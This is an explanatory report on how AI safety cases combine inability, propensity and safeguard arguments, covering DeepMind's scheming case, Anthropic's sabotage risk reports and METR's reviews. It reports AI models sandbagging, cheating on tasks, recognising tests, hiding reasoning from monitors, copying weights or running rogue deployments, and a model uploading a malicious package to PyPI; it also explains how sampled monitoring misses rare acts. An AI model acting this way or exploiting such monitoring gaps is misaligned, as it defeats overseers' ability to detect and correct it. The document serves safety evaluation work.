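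In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and researchers sketched cases based on control and on alignment. Anthropic's risk reports, which the evaluation organisation METR reviews, now combine several legs.

### What each leg has to show

| Leg | Claim | Typical evidence | Assumption it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions | Capability tests, with strong efforts to bring out the model's best performance | A model that fails the tests would also fail at the real task |
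| Propensity | The model would not cause the harm even if it could | Behavioural tests, audits and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | Good behaviour under examination continues in use |
| Safeguard | Filters, monitoring, security or other measures would prevent the harm | Testers' attempts to defeat those measures | The testers are about as resourceful as the users or models that the measures must stop |

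Testing some harms directly would be dangerous, so evaluators working on the inability leg use substitutes called proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues consider a model that might let someone without technical skills find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators give the model "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. To interpret its score, they need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search to help them.

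A low score means little if the evaluators did not try hard. They should improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of successful work, until more effort brings little gain. A foreign government might still get more out of the model by using training data that the evaluators lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the capability limit conservatively. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could also make a low score misleading.

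DeepMind's case depends heavily on inferring real ability from test results. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the stronger claim that it lacked them in actual use.

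The evidence for the propensity leg has to cover situations that never came up in testing. By the earlier calculation, 4,603 failure-free tests give 99% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. A model that only just met this standard could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day. Conditions in use may also differ from those in the tests. They can differ even when the tasks look the same if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the auditors too, by training models with known behaviour and checking whether the auditors can predict it.

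The safeguard leg is the argument that the barriers against harm work. Testers assume that some users or models will look for the best available way to cause harm, so the testers try to find it first. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that once a model is about as capable as human experts, it is hard to justify treating the testers' best attempts as an upper limit on what the model could do. It also predicts that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, which would then need trustworthiness arguments.

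Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to behave differently. If a developer publishes the weights, only the inability leg still offers much protection, and it must account for abilities that users could add through further training.

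### An alignment case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, support the propensity leg mainly with theory about training instead of test results. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work with false results. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. If honesty is the best strategy for both, training should make them more honest. The developers have to defend four claims:

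- training has brought both systems close to their best strategies;
- with those strategies, the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases;
- continued training during use keeps the error rate low;
- the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

All four must be true, so 90% confidence in each would give only about 66% confidence in the whole argument if they were independent. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has not held back good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They suggest adding other arguments for alignment, based on the model's behaviour or its internals, because several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws. For example, a second argument that also gave 66% confidence would raise the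 total to about 88% if the two failed independently.

The fourth claim is largely about safeguards. The copy of the agent that runs experiments works in a datacentre that has no outside connection and is regularly reset by the developers. Buhl and colleagues consider it debatable whether their case is an example of control, alignment or both.

### One harm and several harms

To show how legs combine, Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that might copy itself across the internet. The model is likely to be safe if it cannot do this, or if its weights are secure and the developer adequately monitors its actions on the company's servers. An assessor who was certain that the model could not copy itself could ignore the security and monitoring conditions.

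When an assessor is only partly confident in each leg, the two together can support more confidence than either alone. Suppose an assessor is 60% confident that the model cannot copy itself, 90% confident in the security and 80% confident in the monitoring. Both safeguards have to work, so if they are independent, confidence in the safeguard leg is 72%. The overall claim is in doubt only if both legs fail. If the legs are also independent of each other, the remaining doubt is 40% × 28%, or about 11%, and confidence in the overall claim is about 89%.

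However, a model that can copy itself is probably also better at avoiding detection, so the assessor needs to know how well the monitoring would work against such a model. If confidence in the monitoring is only 50% in that case, the safeguard leg gives 45% and confidence in the overall claim falls to 78%.

For all three legs together, and treating harm as certain if they all fail,

doubt ≤ P(able) × P(disposed | able) × P(not stopped | able and disposed).

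Each factor after the first applies to a model for which the earlier legs have failed, so testing a safeguard on a weak or well-behaved model is poor evidence about the last factor.

Each pathway to harm needs its own support, as fire and electric shock did in the earlier machine example. If there are ten pathways and an assessor is 99% confident that each is safe, doubt about the model's overall safety could still be as high as 10%. Goemans and colleagues warn that risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination.

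In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) divide the permitted risk for a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm from three months of the agent's use. They allow half of this for human malice and split the rest between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each.

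A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's own systems. The draft case assigns the entire allowance for scheming, 1 in 40,000, to the robots' code, which leaves nothing for direct action on the company's systems.

### How the weight shifts as models improve

A developer can rely almost entirely on the model's inability to argue that it would not enable a non-expert to attack infrastructure, as long as the model scores far below an apprentice. Once the model reaches the apprentice's level, the test results become evidence of danger. The case then depends on whether the model refuses to help, and on whether filters, monitoring and security would stop the attacker if the model did not refuse.

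The robot manufacturer faces a misalignment pathway, in which the agent deliberately writes harmful code. Barrett and colleagues use three legs to support the claim that this will not hurt anyone. They took the inability leg from DeepMind's case, but expect to remove it from any later version. They think inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

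The remaining two legs are both safeguards. One is oversight that should catch harmful code before it enters the product, and the other is physical limits on the robot that software cannot override. This combination is useful because the physical limits can protect people even when the oversight has missed something. But the evidence for the oversight leg does not exist yet, and the fictional company uses the case only to decide whether to fund more work. The case has no propensity leg because Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned.

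These invented numbers show what the shift demands of the other legs. For misuse, "disposed" means willing to help the attacker.

| Pathway and model | Able | Disposed, if able | Not stopped, if able and disposed | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, weaker model | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Misuse, stronger model | 100% | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment, weaker model | 1% | 100% (assumed) | 40% | 0.4% |
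| Misalignment, stronger model | 100% | 100% (assumed) | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Without the inability leg, the other legs together have to be 100 times stronger to leave the same doubt. In the misalignment case, if we assume the worst about the model's disposition, the safeguards have to provide all of that extra strength. If evidence justified even 80% confidence in the model's disposition, the chance that the safeguards fail could be 2% instead of 0.4%.

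Developers can get some warning of this shift. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing models on easier versions of the dangerous tasks, to show how large a margin of safety remains. If a model has recently begun to succeed at the easier versions, its developers should already be gathering evidence for the other legs.

### Putting numbers on a cyber-misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper also led by Barrett, applied Bloomfield and Rushby's methods to the cyber template. Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out known types of attack, but they cannot write tests for types nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on the developer to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Barrett's team calculated confidence for this part, which is a safeguard argument within an inability case.

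Their calculation is the source of the earlier example in which a dangerous AI function must be out of service within a week. The confidence in each of its three steps was the product of two figures, one for the claim given the evidence and one for whether the evidence could be trusted. For detecting an attack within a day, these were 60% and 80%, which gives 48%. A seventh figure, 80%, covered the reasoning that joins the three steps to the overall claim, and reduced confidence in that claim from 22% to 17%. The team also tried adding up the doubts, which came to 150%, so this method could not guarantee any confidence in the claim.

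The team chose the inputs for illustration, so the 17% is not an estimate for any real model. The reverse calculation is more informative. To reach 95% confidence in this small part of the case, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%, and a complete case has many more parts. This helps explain why the team is pessimistic about reaching high confidence.

To make estimates easier to reproduce, the paper proposes a version of the Delphi method with AI models as the experts. The models give estimates, then revise them after seeing each other's. However, models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could be misleading.

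The paper suggests diverse sub-arguments but does not calculate how much they would help. The effect could be large. If each of the seven parts had two independent legs, each leg would need only about 91.5% confidence, because two doubts of 8.5% multiply to about 0.7%. If the legs always failed together, each would still need 99.3%. Strengthening only one part would not help much, since a second independent leg with 48% confidence for detecting attacks would raise the total confidence from 17% to 26%.

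### Starting from hazards

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have started in the wrong place. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in other industries begin by describing the system and its surroundings and identifying the hazards. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case reflects this work. AI researchers have instead built on Clymer and colleagues' types of argument, and mostly try to justify releasing a model that already exists.

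Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. Their sample case starts from two hazardous events, a model only pretending to share its developers' goals and a model having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. Developers might, for example, filter information about such weapons out of the training data.

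The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly complain that evidence about the finished product is not enough without evidence about the process and organisation that produced it. The British nuclear rule treats that kind of evidence as a separate leg.

Developers who start from a type of argument can also overlook a pathway to harm. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that DeepMind had not shown that every pathway to harm from scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness. To support its claim about stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm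 Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

In both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents, ordinary controls let a single bad change through, so no stealth was needed. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Neither was sabotage, but somebody with the same access could have made such a change deliberately.

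### The case for the simpler scheme

The criticism is partly overstated, because the early AI papers did not ignore hazards. Clymer and colleagues tell developers to specify unacceptable outcomes, then identify how each part of the system could cause them, before arguing that none of them will. Goemans and colleagues start with broad areas of risk and narrow them to particular attackers, methods and targets. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that what AI researchers call a threat model appears to be much the same as a hazardous event.

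Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood. Inability is also a good starting point because developers do not have to list every kind of attack. If a model cannot help with even the easiest kinds, it is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ones. Any list of hazards for a general-purpose model is likely to be incomplete, but a model too weak to do serious harm is safe even if the list leaves some out. Clymer and colleagues give the early language model GPT-2 as an example of such a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving alignment, and for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do.

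The simpler scheme loses this advantage as models become more capable. Safeguards usually protect against particular ways of causing harm, so a developer who relies on them may have no protection against a pathway the developer has not listed. A case that starts from pathways can also miss some. When Barrett and colleagues compared the robot manufacturer's case with British guidance on malicious employees, they noticed that the case did not consider whether the agent might influence the company's staff.

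## How AI developers' risk reports combine the legs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published risk reports about models in everyday use. Several of these reports deal with sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify results and lead its developers to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Anthropic uses all three legs to argue that such sabotage is unlikely, and METR has reviewed the argument claim by claim.

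### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic (2025) made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- it is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work;
- it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to;
- it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may misbehave in rare situations.

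The claims about unreliability and poor concealment belong to the inability leg, and the claim about goals belongs to the propensity leg. Monitoring and security make up the safeguard leg.

Anthropic then considered nine pathways to catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. A model that misbehaves often, in many unrelated situations, probably has persistent goals, which an audit should detect. A model that attempts difficult sabotage will probably fail visibly before it succeeds, and a few clear attempts could be enough for Anthropic to restrict it or take it out of use.

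Anthropic rated each support for its conclusion as strong, moderate or weak. The ratings for propensity and monitoring were:

| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Frequent, easy | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later models to exploit | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
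| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate on both | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that harm the developer | Rare, easy | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its own weights to an outside server | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderately frequent, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
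| Influencing government decisions | Frequent, moderately difficult | Strong | Moderate |

Leaks are the only pathway that needs neither frequent nor difficult misbehaviour. A model with access to internal documents could post them online in a single session, so the general claims give less assurance here. Anthropic also listed limits on access to sensitive information, the model's clumsiness with unfamiliar tools, and the company's practice of investigating leaks, but rated them all as weak.

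The moderate rating for propensity rested partly on a small test. Opus 4 worked under instructions like those of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked nothing in any of the 11 scenarios, which Anthropic ran ten times each. By the testing formula, 110 independent clean runs would give 95% confidence that the model leaks in fewer than about 2.7% of such situations. But ten runs of the same scenario are probably not independent. If each scenario counted as one run, the 11 clean runs would support a limit of only about 24%.

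Anthropic called leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident. It tolerated this risk, and the weak legs of the argument against it, because it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways would. A leak would mainly reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage, which would make a catastrophe more likely only if Anthropic is right that its own success makes one less likely.

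### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has four general claims:

1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
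3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out long plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place.

Anthropic considers none of Claims 1, 2 and 3 sufficient alone, but they are not three separate legs. Claim 1 gives the initial confidence that the model is harmless, before anyone has examined it. Claim 2 adds the evidence, which depends on Claim 3 because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have fooled the assessors. The safeguards similarly depend on Claim 4, because Anthropic describes them as "relatively modest" and they might not stop a model that could plan in secret.

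The four claims therefore form two legs, propensity and safeguards, and each depends on a claim about what Opus 4.6 cannot do. If the model is much better at concealment than Anthropic believes, both legs weaken.

For Claim 1, Anthropic cites its experience with similar models already in wide use, and training tasks that it considers too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. Its researchers have also tried to train misaligned models, and found it hard to make the misalignment consistent or subtle. Anthropic warns that this reasoning won't cover every future model, because it depends on having a recent predecessor with similar training and abilities.

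Part of the evidence for Claim 3 comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it had to work without written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. This conclusion is reasonable if the model has to deceive people repeatedly, but less so if one success would be enough to cause harm. Another test concerned misbehaviour too rare to show up before release, but Anthropic could not get the model to perform properly on it and did not trust the result.

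In one test of an automated auditor, researchers instructed an older model to behave in ten odd ways. The auditor, working alone, found seven of them. It missed, among others, a form of deliberately poor research work, which resembles the first pathway in the pilot report.

### How the answer on sandbagging relies on Claim 1

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have sandbagged (pretended to be less capable than it is) in mathematics and programming, because Anthropic had trained it hard to do well at such tasks. Anthropic has no such argument for the tests of sabotage skills, where it admits that sandbagging is harder to rule out. It still expects sandbagging to be unlikely there "for the reasons discussed in Claim 1".

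Claim 3 thus relies partly on the SHADE-Arena scores, and trust in those scores relies partly on Claim 1. This is a sound way to estimate how often such scores mislead across all models, most of which presumably have no dangerous goals. It doesn't help to show that the assessment would work if Claim 1 were false. The chance that a model has dangerous goals and the assessment misses them is

P(dangerous goals) × P(missed | dangerous goals).

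The second probability applies only to models that have such goals, so evidence that such goals are rare cannot reduce it. Those models also have the most reason to sandbag.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models have dangerous goals, and that the assessment would miss 10% of these if the sabotage tests measured their skills correctly. The chance that a model is dangerous and goes undetected is then 0.5%. But if half of the dangerous models sandbag on the tests, and the assessment misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 45% of dangerous models. The chance rises to 2.25%, 4.5 times as high, although dangerous goals are no more common.

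### The safeguards

Internally, Anthropic relies on staff to report strange behaviour, human reviewers to check code before it enters shared codebases, and security controls to protect the model's weights. An automatic monitor based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, also examines at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces for most employees.

Checking a sample works much better against frequent misbehaviour than against a single act. A monitor that examined a random 10% of actions and recognised every bad one it saw would catch a lone bad action one time in ten. If the model took 22 bad actions, the monitor would catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. This is another reason pathways that need little misbehaviour are hard to defend against.

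Anthropic had tested parts of its automatic monitoring but not the whole process. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and depended on users and researchers to report problems.

### Ratings without a formula

Anthropic judged the overall risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It described its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings as "all load-bearing" for most pathways, so a substantial change in any one could greatly increase the risk. An argument with several legs can still need all of them, because the claim may survive the loss of one but be left with too much doubt. If four independent legs each cut the doubt to a tenth, losing one leaves ten times as much doubt.

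Neither sabotage report has a rule for combining the ratings into a verdict. In the pilot, Anthropic said that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. The role of judgement becomes clearer when one compares the two reports. The list for Opus 4.6 leaves out leaks. For the eight remaining pathways, the propensity ratings stayed the same, but several other supports became weaker:

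| Pathway | Support | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work on safety research | Limited dependence on AI | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying weights to an outside server | Detection | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying weights to an outside server | Security of the weights | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying weights to an outside server | Inability to fund and maintain itself | Moderate | Weak |
| Unauthorised copies inside the company | Inability to carry out complex actions | Moderate | Not listed |
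| Sabotage at other developers | Limited use of Claude | Moderate | Weak |
| Influencing governments | Limited use of Claude | Strong | Moderate |
| Influencing governments | Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

None of the shared supports received a higher rating, yet the overall verdict did not change. Anthropic used more realistic tests and studied the model's internals more closely the second time, so its evidence may have improved in ways that a three-step scale is too coarse to show. Even so, readers cannot tell from the ratings how far they would have to fall before the verdict changed.

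Anthropic is more definite about what would make it reconsider. It would see clear reason for concern about the safeguards if a model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, or if a new model were used in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. These conditions don't show how confident anyone should be today, but outsiders can check some of them.

### METR's reviews

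METR saw unredacted versions of both sabotage reports and could question Anthropic about them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most, or which evidence would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might not be complex. It said training could make such behaviour "instinctual", so that the model never wrote anything about it that a monitor could find.

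After questions from METR, Anthropic also found a problem with the model's written reasoning, which both the auditors and the monitors relied on as evidence. Anthropic had at first indicated that training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still having them.

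METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, accepts the overall verdict and agrees with Claims 1, 2 and 4. METR was "uncertain" about Claim 3, that the model could not have hidden its goals from the assessment. It thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and that Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected the model's behaviour.

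METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the assessment had caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had checked the two models differently. None of this behaviour was very serious, but METR suspected there might be more.

These doubts matter most for three pathways: poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and influence on governments. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about them because Anthropic's argument depends so much on the alignment assessment. Anthropic had also rated the evidence on propensity for these three as strong, the highest rating in the report. If Opus 4.6 could fool the assessment, those ratings would be the least reliable.

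METR agreed with Claim 4 but wanted better evidence for it, including tests in which researchers train a model to be as good as possible at reasoning in secret. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of Claude Code activity, up from 10%, and use several different AI models for important reviews.

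Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it. METR says that one minor rewording to protect confidential details did not affect its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Deployment experience as a further leg

METR (2026) admitted that its confidence that the risk was very low came partly from evidence outside Anthropic's argument. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

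Deployment experience is a valuable leg because it doesn't depend on testers inventing realistic scenarios, and because users give a model far more varied work than any assessment can. Anthropic relies on this experience in Claim 1, where the good record of earlier models supports confidence in the new one.

The record is much better at ruling out common problems than rare disasters. At the earlier figure of a million uses a day, three weeks without a serious incident would give 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than about once in 7 million uses. A model that only just met that limit would still cause about one serious incident a week.

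Incidents also enter the record only if somebody notices them. Anthropic learns about sabotage in outside use mainly through voluntary reports, so subtle sabotage at another company might never be recorded. A lack of monitoring can therefore cause both the deployment leg and the safeguard leg to fail.

A misaligned model might also behave well for months to avoid being caught while it waits for a better opportunity. Anthropic accepts this possibility but considers it very unlikely at current levels of ability, because it would expect less careful models to have made revealing mistakes first.

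The biggest practical limitation is that the evidence arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model. At that point, the developer has only the record of earlier models, which helps only if they are similar to the new one. METR thought the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

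### A staff survey as a leg

By early 2026, Anthropic was running out of tests that its best model, Opus 4.6, could not pass. The model had passed most of the automated tests of AI research ability, and on one task it made a program run 427 times faster, well above the threshold of 300. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support the claim that the model could not do a researcher's job. None of them believed that better tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

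METR pointed out that three of the 16 had first said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their answers. If Anthropic questioned only the people who gave the worrying answers, it was following the same stopping rule that Birge described among physicists.

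Even without that problem, the 16 answers are not 16 separate legs, because the employees all work at one company, use the same model with the same tools, and see many of the same failures. They can all underestimate what the model would do with better tools.

A different report led to a stronger objection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the company's models as a whole and considers four threats. The main leg varies with the threat:

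| Threat | Main support | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Propensity and safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Inability | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Inability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

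In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its rating. It found that a survey Anthropic cited about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

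The argument also had a gap that no survey could have filled. Anthropic argued that the model was far from fully automating research, but AI could speed up research considerably, and dangerously, before that point.

METR said that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage, but in that case it found Anthropic's argument mostly adequate, with weak points.

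### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored these models.

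METR divided the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents can carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). The inability, propensity and safeguard legs are arguments that the agents lack the means, motive and opportunity, respectively.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. None of the three legs therefore gave firm protection against small rogue deployments. Protection against robust ones came from the agents' inability to create them, and METR expected this protection to weaken substantially within months.

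This fits METR's view that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, since a small group of unauthorised agents that people can shut down is not a catastrophe.

The companies could not veto the report, but until they approved the use of their confidential information, they could withdraw from the exercise without public notice. They could also remove details, and METR disclosed these removals only when it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

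METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from its overall conclusion whose safeguards were weakest. The clearest contrast is between the published arguments of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on inability alone. This makes it easier for outsiders to test, but nothing else in the argument supports the conclusion if the model turns out to be more capable than DeepMind thought. Anthropic's argument has other support if one part fails, but it is harder to tell how much each part contributes.

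METR had used another method when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, and later adapted the list for its review of Anthropic's pilot. One assumption in the Anthropic version was that developers had not trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. A list like this makes hidden assumptions explicit and gives a reviewer something definite to check, but it does not add a leg.

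### The Mythos models and the August report

In April 2026 Anthropic published a separate report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model than Opus 4.6. The report examines background expectations, the monitoring of training, and specific abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people cannot read. Anthropic's overall judgement was that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models" (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

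The argument still needed something like Claim 3. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had tested the monitoring of training. Its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

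An incident with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, counted against the propensity leg. Anthropic reported that the model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record of the incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

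On 14 August Anthropic published its next company-wide risk report. In it, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report also disclosed a model for internal use only, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The public never uses this model, so public experience can't provide a further leg of the argument for its safety.

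thezvi also lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic had again exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, the kind of pressure that METR's questions had brought to light in 2025. After that review, Anthropic had said that it was moving away from the practice.

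The most direct failure of a safeguard involved the automatic filters Anthropic uses to block requests for help making biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, while they were still off for those chats, Anthropic listed the filters among its main protections and rated the risk from known types of biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It had tested the filters by paying outsiders to find ways past them, but such tests measure how well a filter works when it is on, so they cannot reveal that it is off for some users.

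## What can defeat several AI legs at once

The inability, propensity and safeguard legs rest on different claims, but much of the evidence for all three comes from watching the same model in tests and reading what it writes. If the model recognises the tests, or its written reasoning is misleading, more than one leg can fail. Reactor software, by contrast, does not normally detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

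### Sandbagging

A low score on a capability test supports the inability leg only if the model tried to do well. Whether it tried depends on its disposition, so the inability leg relies on an assumption from the propensity leg. A model with hidden goals might deliberately fail the capability tests and behave well in the alignment tests, which would make both legs look sound when neither was.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, a digest of recent research, reports that models already show awareness of test situations and can sandbag, lowering their performance to roughly that of a weaker system. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, explains that the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to minimise sandbagging when they measure a model's abilities, and to include safety margins in their decisions.

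A margin covers only a limited amount of sandbagging. If a developer sets the danger line at half of an apprentice's score, the inability leg still holds when a model that scores below the line is underperforming by a third, because its real score would be below three quarters of the apprentice's. The leg fails if the model can sandbag to any score.

A more direct remedy is for developers to train the model on the test tasks, or very similar ones, and reward correct answers. A model that holds back then loses reward, so its score should rise towards its real ability whatever its goals are. If this works, the inability leg no longer depends on the model being honest.

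The method needs tasks whose answers developers can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce for skills such as carrying out a long plan in secret. A model could also deliberately underperform from the start of training, which is the gap that Buhl and colleagues found in their argument based on debate. The training may also teach the model something new, so that its score overstates what the original model could do. Overstating is safer than understating, but it leaves the developer with a more dangerous copy to guard.

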